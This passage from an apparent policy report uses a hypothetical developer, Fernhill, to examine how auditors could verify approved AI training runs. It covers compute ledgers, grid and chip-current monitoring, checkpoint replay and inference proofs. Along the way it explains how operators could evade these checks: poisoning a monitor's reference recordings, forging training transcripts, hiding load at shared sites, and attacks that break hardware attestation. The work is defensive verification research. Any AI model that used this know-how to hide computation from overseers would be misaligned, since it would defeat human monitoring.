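If the two sides differ, Fernhill has to explain the remainder. Its 100,000 accelerators provide about 138.9 million hours over the 58 days of the approved run, and it might account for those hours like this.

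| Use | Million accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved run | 69.4 | 50.0% |
| Serving customers | 45.0 | 32.4% |
| Safety work and small experiments | 11.0 | 7.9% |
| Idle | 9.7 | 7.0% |
| Unexplained | 3.8 | 2.7% |

The missing 3.8 million hours could have an ordinary cause, such as logging software that crashed. They could also have been used for undeclared computation, which at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would total 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold.

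The idle hours deserve at least as much suspicion, because on paper a chip that is switched off looks the same as one running an unrecorded job. If all of Fernhill's chips recorded as idle had been working, they would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the account would still balance. The account would also miss a second data centre full of unregistered chips.

### Compute disclosures every two weeks

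The most detailed plan for keeping such accounts is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the accelerator-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields would depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Model and data | Transcript | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
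| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | None | Links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Answering customers | Access key or login | Model and number of tokens | Yes, unless the customer's data may not be retained | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model and number of tokens | Yes, with the same exception | Whether the output feeds into training; links to research jobs it launched |
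| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model and number of tokens | Yes, with the same exception | Links to the work it monitors |

The links matter because AI agents now start research jobs themselves. If an internal coding agent launches 500 experiments overnight, an auditor can trace them all back to the person or job that started the agent.

The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) counts a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips as about 18 H100s, or 2.25 per chip. If Fernhill declared all of its 10,000 B200s but counted each as only two H100s, its accounts would omit the equivalent of 2,500 H100s. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in compute accounting can create loopholes.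 Larsen and Dean propose that each company publish its conversion ratios, so that outsiders can at least see them.

Next, software and staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. This step determines whether a company has kept within a cap, but it doesn't help find missing hours, because a mislabelled job still appears in the total. The company also estimates its idle time, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in service. In Larsen and Dean's example, idle time is 7 per cent of the total.

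Every two weeks, the company would publish the resulting allocation, its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. A mislabelled project that used 10 per cent of that compute would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.9^30). One that used 2 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of appearing in a single report and a 91 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of four.

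An outside auditor then has to verify the disclosure. Lifland notes that the auditor must check the compute they can see and find out whether there is any more. The random sample helps only with the first task. Larsen and Dean worry particularly about work on computers outside the company's fleet and about mislabelled research, since both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They recommend that companies explicitly deny both in the reports, and eventually publish the reports through a channel that carries legal liability, such as their financial disclosures.

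*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and other uses, will probably not be enough to catch a covert project, and calls for evidence of individual jobs. VCAD's internal records would provide some of this evidence but the published percentages would not, so the scheme depends on the auditor's access to the records behind them.

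### What an error of 6 per cent would allow

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic version of VCAD is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. This figure is a forecast for the strengthened system, which nobody has built, and does not apply to ordinary logging.

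The amount of compute that could go unexplained also depends on what the 6 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, Fernhill could leave 8.3 million accelerator-hours unexplained over the 58 days, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. If it is a share of capability research, and the approved run is Fernhill's only such research, the unexplained compute falls to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the error might also be jobs put in the wrong category, which the auditor could still see.

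Either way, unexplained hours do not necessarily mean there is a hidden model. Fernhill would have to combine them into a usable run, which is difficult if they are scattered across thousands of chips, ten minutes at a time. But auditors should add up the unexplained remainder from one report to the next. Six per cent of Fernhill's compute over a fortnight is only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so four consecutive fortnightly reports could each look tolerable while the total passed 10^25 FLOP.

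With an error of this size, auditors could show that Fernhill had moved half its chips from research to customers, but they could not rule out one undeclared run near the threshold. To rule one out, they need evidence that doesn't come from Fernhill's own logs.

### Which evidence can find what

| Evidence | A whole hidden site | Hidden activity at a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Power data from the grid | Yes, if the site uses the grid | Extra chips, when combined with meters inside |
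| Satellite images | Yes, if the site is large | No |
| Purchase, lease and cloud records | Yes | Extra chips, but not what they compute |
| Physical inspections | Yes, if inspectors choose the right building | Extra chips, and sometimes what they compute |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Power meters at the site | No | Partly |
| Network monitoring | Occasionally, through traffic to the site | Yes, on the monitored cables |
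| Current sensors on chips | No | Yes, on those chips |

Purchase records are the cheapest place to start. A hidden data centre needs chips, transformers, cooling equipment and a building, and each supplier keeps its own accounts. An auditor who compares Fernhill's bank payments with its registry entries could find a payment to a cloud provider that Fernhill never disclosed. The method works less well if a separate company with no visible link to Fernhill makes the payments.

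Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that can easily explain what a project was for. A technician might know about an unlisted room, or a researcher about an unlisted model. But regulators can't count on getting a tip when they need one, and as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people need to know about a hidden run. Tips can also be mistaken or malicious, so they are best used to decide where to inspect.

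### Finding a hidden site

Parshall estimates that satellites can readily detect facilities of about 10 megawatts or more. An H100 uses about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60 per cent. If Fernhill repeated its approved run on 50,000 H100s at another site, the site would draw about 80 megawatts. But a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same 58 days would need only 5,000 chips and 8 megawatts, so satellites might miss it.

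The electricity company would have a better chance of noticing. According to Parshall, each line leaving a local substation typically carries about 6 megawatts, so an 8-megawatt customer would need more than one. Much smaller sites also have distinctive loads. Parshall examined clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave unregistered. Each cluster draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 typical American households, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as an AI cluster's.

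Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they did this at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total recorded by customers' meters there, and looked for the source wherever the two didn't match. It reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent.

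A cluster is harder to find when it shares a meter with a factory or a large office, because its load blends into the owner's. Grid data can then narrow down the list of buildings, but someone has to visit them. If a hidden network has k sites and inspectors visit a random fraction f of the possible buildings, the chance of finding at least one site is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 100,000 possible buildings, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000 visits if there are 100 hidden sites and about 26,000 if there are ten. Splitting a run among many small sites therefore makes each site harder to see but gives inspectors more chances to find one.

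Parshall concludes that in many scenarios the number of visits would be of the same order as the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. That is a large programme, but an ordinary one for a government. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power, which grid data alone would miss.

Under the agreement in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the United States and China could demand visits to specific sites they suspected, in addition to inspecting buildings chosen at random. Equipment or records found at one site might then lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

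### Measuring power at a known site

Inside a data centre the regulator already knows about, auditors can use power measurements to look for unregistered chips or undeclared work on registered chips. These measurements are much better evidence of unregistered chips than of undeclared work.

If Fernhill's 100,000 accelerators and their cooling draw 160 megawatts, the meter at the gate should match the sum of the meters on the registered racks and the cooling plant. A gate meter with an error of 0.5 per cent could be wrong by 0.8 megawatts, enough to run about 500 undeclared chips. Those chips would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The auditors need to meter the cooling separately because its share of the power varies widely between buildings.

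Undeclared work on registered chips is harder to find because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and an outside meter can't measure them. Suppose each operation in Fernhill's approved run could plausibly use anywhere from 2 to 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the auditor has to accept the higher figure and Fernhill achieves the lower one, Fernhill would have 5 × 10^13 joules to spare on a run of 10^26 FLOP. That would power 2.5 × 10^25 hidden operations at 2 picojoules each, provided Fernhill had the chip time to run them.

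Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a general version of this limit and measured energy use on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a format in which the chip runs twice as fast. This worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since it gives the cheating operator every advantage at once, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41 per cent.

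The limit fell sharply, to 5.9 per cent, when the auditor could repeat the declared work and the operator had to accept tight restrictions. This is a share of the chips' peak capacity, so it doesn't confirm Larsen and Dean's similar figure. If Fernhill's chips were H100s, which each have a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and the same limit applied, 2.9 × 10^25 operations could still be hidden over the 58 days.

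The rhythm of a data centre's power use reveals more than the total. In training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this pulse as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of periods without training. The best of eight hiding strategies concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this strategy took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

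These results are encouraging for a cheap meter, but they come from simulated data, and other machines with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. The simulations also did not test a case like Fernhill, where half the building already houses an approved training run of the same size. A single meter at the gate would pick up that run's pulse every day, so the auditors would need a separate meter for the half that is supposed to be serving customers.

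In network monitoring, a device on the cables copies or fingerprints the data that move between machines, and auditors later compare these records with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on several earlier proposals for network devices, including ones that limit the bandwidth between machines to prevent some kinds of work. Fingerprints can distinguish jobs that use the same amount of power, but only if the auditors know about every cable.

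### Listening to a single chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests how much an auditor can learn from the current flowing into one accelerator. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering requests, training a small model or doing other work. The sensor doesn't depend on any software the operator controls.

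The method trains software on recordings of declared work, so it needs no examples of cheating. Here, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The software scores each five-second window by how different it looks from that work. The threshold is the score that only 5 per cent of windows exceed in further recordings of declared work. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

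The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In one test, the chip alternated between declared work and bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor found all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases, the alarm was already on when the burst began.

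The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the false alarm occurred. The chip spent less than half an hour generating text, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour for a working chip. The test also used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector.

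The main weakness is the reference recordings, from which the monitor learns what declared work looks like. They have to come from the operator's own chip, so a dishonest operator could train a model while the auditor is recording. If that training gets into the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rises until similar training no longer exceeds it. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to about 28 minutes of honest recordings, and the monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. If training gets into the recordings that the monitor learns from, the monitor treats it as normal. When training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the monitor missed an entire run of a common type.

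Auditors can't identify a corrupted monitor by watching it during declared work, because it raises no alarms then, just as a good one doesn't. Testing it with obvious training isn't enough either, because after the 90 seconds of contamination the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training. Auditors would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles the declared work. They would also need recordings from several days, since a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days.

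An honest mistake in the reference can be easier to spot. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. But when Kimpson left it out of the recordings the monitor learned from and included it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms.

### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but separate monitors with the same rate on Fernhill's 100,000 accelerators would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 people would have to be working on them at any given moment. The rate could be much higher, because most of Fernhill's chips are busy and the study provides little evidence about busy chips.

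To limit auditors to one false investigation a week, the system would have to dismiss all but one of about 1.9 million false alarms while keeping the real ones. Grouping alarms could filter out many of the false ones, because a useful hidden run needs many chips at once, whereas random errors are scattered. If false alarms were independent, about 190 would start in an average minute, usually give or take about 14, so a hidden run that started on 1,000 chips in the same minute would stand out immediately. An operator could start the chips gradually, so auditors should also watch how many chips are in alarm at the same time, especially on the same network.

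Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because a software update or a new type of customer request could change the current in thousands of chips at once and look exactly like a hidden run. Grouping does not remove such errors and may make them more convincing.

The auditors therefore need to confirm a cluster of alarms with a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic, the pattern of power use in that row of racks, or a rerun of the job that Fernhill says was running. If two further checks each let through one false alarm in a thousand, about two a week would remain. If each check recognised 95 per cent of real hidden work, together they would confirm about 90 per cent of it. Both figures depend on the checks failing for different reasons.

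Computing centres already confirm alarms in stages when they look for faulty equipment. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a machine whose power rose from 690 watts to bursts of about 915 watts when a job began. A simple power check flagged the rise, but the system sent no alert because later checks showed that the job was behaving normally and the readings were physically consistent. In another test, a machine with no scheduled job drew an extra 130 watts for four hours, and the alert lasted exactly that long. Comparing power use with the job schedule would also help auditors check Fernhill's 9.7 million idle hours. But because they can't trust Fernhill's schedule the way a computing centre trusts its own, they would need at least one source of confirmation that Fernhill doesn't control.

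The auditors could also use fewer sensors. One for every 1,000 chips would mean 100 sensors and, at the same rate, about 11 false alarms an hour. But Kimpson did not test a sensor on more than one chip, and a small hidden job might go undetected among the declared work on the other 999 chips. A reasonable compromise would be to meter every row continuously and move a few hundred chip sensors around the building at random, so that Fernhill could not predict which chips the auditors would be watching.

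Even a confirmed alarm would show only that a chip had done something Fernhill did not declare. In Kimpson's test, undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. Fernhill might have forgotten to declare a new service for customers, and the auditors should ask whether it did before anyone orders the approved run to stop.

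## Checking that the approved run is the one that took place

Even if auditors could account for every accelerator-hour at Fernhill, they would not know what the 50,000 approved chips had trained. Fernhill could have used all 69.4 million hours to train a different model on other data, and the power meter readings and registry entries would still match its request.

In each step of training, the chips measure the model's errors on a batch of data and adjust the weights slightly. Every so often, the engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights and any other numbers the software needs to continue training. Anyone with a checkpoint, the code, the next batches of data and enough suitable chips can calculate the checkpoint that should follow. This lets auditors connect the approved request to the finished model.

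| Link | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request to code and data | The files match the hashes in the logged request | Fernhill ran different files |
| Code and data to checkpoints | Repeating part of the training gives the next checkpoint | The checkpoints describe a run on other chips |
| Checkpoints to chips | Records made by the chips match the checkpoints | Some chips kept no records |
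| Last checkpoint to final weights | The hash matches the registry entry for model M-5 | Fernhill uses another model and calls it M-5 |

Files are easy to compare using hashes, but it is much harder to show that the declared code and data produced the checkpoints and that the run used the approved chips.

### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do both. Applied to Fernhill, it would work like this:

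1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly stops the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a piece of it.
2. The chip hashes the copy. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. Fernhill keeps the copy itself.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
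4. For each hash, Fernhill supplies a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints. At this stage, the inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
5. Fernhill loads the real files onto a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there repeats parts of the training to test whether the transcript leads to the snapshot.
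6. If it does, other programs on the cluster compare the transcript with the approval.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because Fernhill could otherwise load innocuous weights just before each one. A snapshot of even part of a model identifies a run well, because it contains millions of values that different training would almost never reproduce.

Inspectors could find a large run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose Fernhill secretly kept training a model for 30 days past a legal limit, using another 10^25 FLOP. That would occupy about 9,600 of its 100,000 chips. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's examples, each of those 9,600 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − e^−3) of saving at least one during the 30 days. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have a 0.096 × 0.95, or about 9 per cent, chance of holding incriminating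 evidence, and a sample of 32 chips would include at least one such chip about 95 per cent of the time. Snapshots from before the limit would not prove a breach, because Fernhill could still have stopped in time.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors an international inspectorate would need. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections each per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

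The scheme depends on firmware that the owner cannot replace, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The same chips also run climate models and other work that produces no model weights to record, so some chips would have to be exempt until firmware can reliably detect training. In April 2026, Ansari still classed this kind of proof as needing research and lacking a working prototype.

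### Proof-of-learning and forged histories

The transcript check builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help a developer prove that it had trained a disputed model. The developer saves its settings, data order and checkpoints. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If W is the declared checkpoint and W′ is the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the segment when

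‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance ε allows for small differences between honest runs.

Jia and colleagues designed their check to stop a thief who had the final weights and the data but not the training history. Shavit reports that later researchers forged histories that passed this check. The methods available in 2023 still relied on rules of thumb and had no proof of security. A regulator would face a stronger opponent, because Fernhill would know the true history and might be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than it used on the run. Shavit calls this harder task proof-of-training-transcript and leaves a secure, efficient method as an open problem.

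Requiring Fernhill to log the hash of its settings and data order before training helps the regulator somewhat, because Fernhill can't design them to lead to snapshots that don't exist yet. Fernhill's request already fixes the code and the list of data files, so it would need to add only the order of the batches and the seed, a short number from which software generates the random starting weights. A fixed seed also stops Fernhill from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The regulator could derive the seed from its signature on the approval, so that a run that really started from the resulting weights could not have begun before the approval.

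This works less well for reinforcement learning, because Fernhill can't commit in advance to answers that the model generates during training. Fernhill could log a hash of each batch as the model produces it, but by then Fernhill would know much more about the model it was trying to disguise.

### How many segments to check

Suppose Fernhill saves a checkpoint every 500 seconds. The run lasts 5 million seconds, so it has 10,000 segments. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If a fraction f of the segments are false, n independent random checks find at least one with probability

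P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time, and 459 checks do so 99 per cent of the time.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, but the computation each check takes depends on the length of the segment. Repeating 300 of Fernhill's segments would take 3 per cent of the original computation, or about 2.1 million accelerator-hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 87 days. Segments a tenth as long would cut the time to about nine days but require ten times as many checkpoints. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes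 per checkpoint, so 10,000 checkpoints would need 8.1 petabytes of storage and 100,000 would need 81 petabytes.

The most important assumption behind the formula is that the sample is random and Fernhill can't predict it. The auditors should therefore draw the segments only after Fernhill has logged the hash of every checkpoint. They could use a public random number released afterwards, so that neither side controls the choice.

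It also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If a check detects one with probability r, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − rf)^n. With r at 50 per cent and f at 1 per cent, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of success, and about 600 are needed to get back to 95 per cent. If Fernhill can forge segments that the check never detects, r is zero and no number of checks will help.

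Random checks can miss a serious breach if it involves very few segments. An hour of training on forbidden data would affect about seven of the 10,000 segments, and 300 random checks would have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Fernhill could also follow the approved plan to the end and then declare a final checkpoint from a different run. That would take a single false segment, which 300 random checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding. Auditors should therefore always repeat the first and last segments, along with any in which the weights changed unusually fast, and sample the rest at random. Snapshots from the chips would also help, because they could reveal a model that doesn't appear in the transcript.

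### Why honest reruns disagree

Fernhill could repeat a segment with the same code, data and chips and still get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences grow.

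These differences could ruin the sampling plan. If honest segments failed the check 1 per cent of the time, an honest Fernhill would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. A larger tolerance would prevent that, but it would also make forged segments more likely to pass.

The better solution is to make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every calculation. The auditors can then compare hashes and reject any difference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through the model's attention layers. At the same rates, Fernhill's 58-day run would take between one and five days longer.

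That estimate may be too low for a run on 50,000 chips. Developers often split individual layers of a large model among several chips, which then have to add up their partial results. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fast way to add them isn't repeatable for large transfers, and the available repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. They propose writing special software for the task. At least two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already use repeatable software in production training, so this seems to be an engineering problem.

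The trusted cluster would also have to add numbers in the same order as the original run, even though it has far fewer chips than Fernhill used. It would probably need the same type of accelerator and the same software versions. Shavit expects such clusters to be quite hard to maintain, and suggests that verifiers could instead ask the developer for further details that only someone with the real transcript could supply. A few hundred reruns on a well-matched cluster still look like the most convincing test of a transcript that a domestic regulator could organise in the next few years.

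### Statements signed by the hardware

Attestation would take much less computation than repeating the work. When a chip with this feature starts up, a protected part of it checks that the chip's firmware is genuine and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. This report and a similar one from the server's main processor can together show which program the machine has loaded. If the program's hash matches the one in Fernhill's request, the auditors have evidence that it is the same program, without seeing its code.

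The auditors have to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and the secrecy of its key. Researchers have repeatedly broken one past system, Intel's SGX, which protects small areas of a processor's memory. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe among the attacks. Plundervolt caused errors by lowering the processor's voltage, and SGAxe recovered the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge them. Ansari also notes that the cryptography is part of the hardware, so the owner may have to replace the chip if a signature scheme becomes insecure.

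Attestation also did not yet cover large training clusters in the spring of 2026. Ansari's April survey found that confidential computing on accelerators, which provides these reports, did not support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the technology as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also describes protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited and recommends enclosures that prevent or record tampering.

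For now, attestation seems most useful on small systems, such as the trusted cluster where auditors repeat Fernhill's segments. Both sides could guard that cluster and use attestation to confirm that it was running the agreed software. Attestations from Fernhill's own data centre would be weaker evidence, because Fernhill controls the building. For verification between rival states, *AViD Workshop 2026* says that measurements taken from outside the chips are likely to be more robust against some kinds of manipulation.

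### Proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust either the hardware or a shared cluster. A developer could prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. Until recently, producing these proofs took too much computation to be practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint in which a proof for Llama-3 8B, a small model, took 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) on one processor core.

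Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, presents FlashProve, a much faster system for proving that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token, so FlashProve has to prove only the part that the model used.

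*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the system works in two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. It then produces a proof for each reply, and can do so in batches after the model has answered. A request can contain at most 1,024 tokens.

| Measure | Result on one H100 |
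|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing cost compared with normal inference | 72 times as much on average, 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Fernhill spent 45 million accelerator-hours serving customers during the 58 days. Proving every reply would take at least 3.2 billion more, which would occupy all 100,000 of its chips for over three and a half years. Proving a random sample would take very little computation by comparison. If 1 per cent of the replies came from a different model, 300 proofs would reveal it about 95 per cent of the time, and at FlashProve's speed a single H100 could produce 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. For this to work, Fernhill would have to commit to all its requests and replies before the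 auditors chose their sample. The 1,024-token limit would also exclude long conversations and most work by AI agents.

Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (it accepts honest proofs), sound (a false statement has a negligible chance of passing) and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that these guarantees cover only part of the system. Of the two programs that check proofs, the slow one is formally guaranteed to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, meant for everyday use, gave the same result on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

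Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider records the steps of its calculation in a Merkle tree, the same structure that an approval log uses, and then reveals a random selection of them for checking. On Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier, this reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Like sampling segments of a training run, this method would miss an error in any part that isn't revealed.

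### Why proving training is harder

An inference proof starts from finished weights, so it doesn't show how the developer made them. If Fernhill trained M-5 on forbidden data with twice the approved compute, it could commit to the resulting weights, and every FlashProve proof would still be valid. The proofs would help with the last step, showing that the model in use is the one in the registry. FlashProve's test used a version of Maverick compressed to 4-bit weights, so the registry would need a commitment to each version of M-5 that Fernhill serves and some evidence that each came from the approved weights.

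The amount of computation is another obstacle. Training repeats its calculations over millions of steps, and each step also includes a backward pass and an update to the weights. Even if proving Fernhill's whole run took only 72 times as much computation as the run itself, the 50,000 chips would need more than 11 years. The real figure would probably be far higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the computation used in training, which would take Fernhill's chips about 79,000 years.

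The proofs also use different arithmetic from the accelerators that train the model. Existing proof systems convert the model's numbers into a form in which sums are exact, while accelerators round as they calculate. The mismatch is acceptable when proving a single reply, but a proof about training has to match the rounded results at every step. Otherwise it describes a different run from the one that took place.

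Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead by proving only the steps that an auditor selects. Before training, the developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design. During training, the chips would hash intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network cables recorded hashes of the messages between machines. When the auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that the results matched both sets of hashes. Without the network devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

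They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the full system. The group expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems.

Some researchers would concentrate on inference because it is easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes ways to confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Lui does not oppose this work but warns against pursuing it alone, since checks on training would allow some training to continue. An approval regime needs those checks because its purpose is to let runs like Fernhill's go ahead. Inference checks could still cover the chips meant to serve customers.

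The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models like the one in FlashProve's test. If any of these applied to M-5, Fernhill's auditors would still need a trusted cluster.

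## What auditors examine and how much access they need

Auditors at Fernhill's data centre could count chips, repeat parts of the training, read staff messages or test the finished model for dangerous skills. Where they should start depends on whether they want to know what Fernhill did or what its model can do.

### Compliance and capability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of models and of the organisations that run them. Under these definitions, an auditor would verify that Fernhill stayed within 10^26 FLOP and evaluate whether its model, M-5, could help someone make a biological weapon.

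Fernhill could meet every condition of its approval and still produce a dangerous model if the forecasts in its request were wrong. It could also exceed its compute budget by a quarter and produce a harmless one. The auditors should report separately on whether Fernhill complied and whether the model is dangerous, because a breach calls for a penalty and a dangerous model calls for tighter conditions on its use.

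Compliance is easier to audit than the safety case, because the request form turns most of it into numbers, dates and hashes. Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation group METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence either way. Auditors can follow a fixed procedure to check Fernhill's chip count, but assessing its safety case will be closer to a research project, and two competent teams may disagree.

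### The audit step by step

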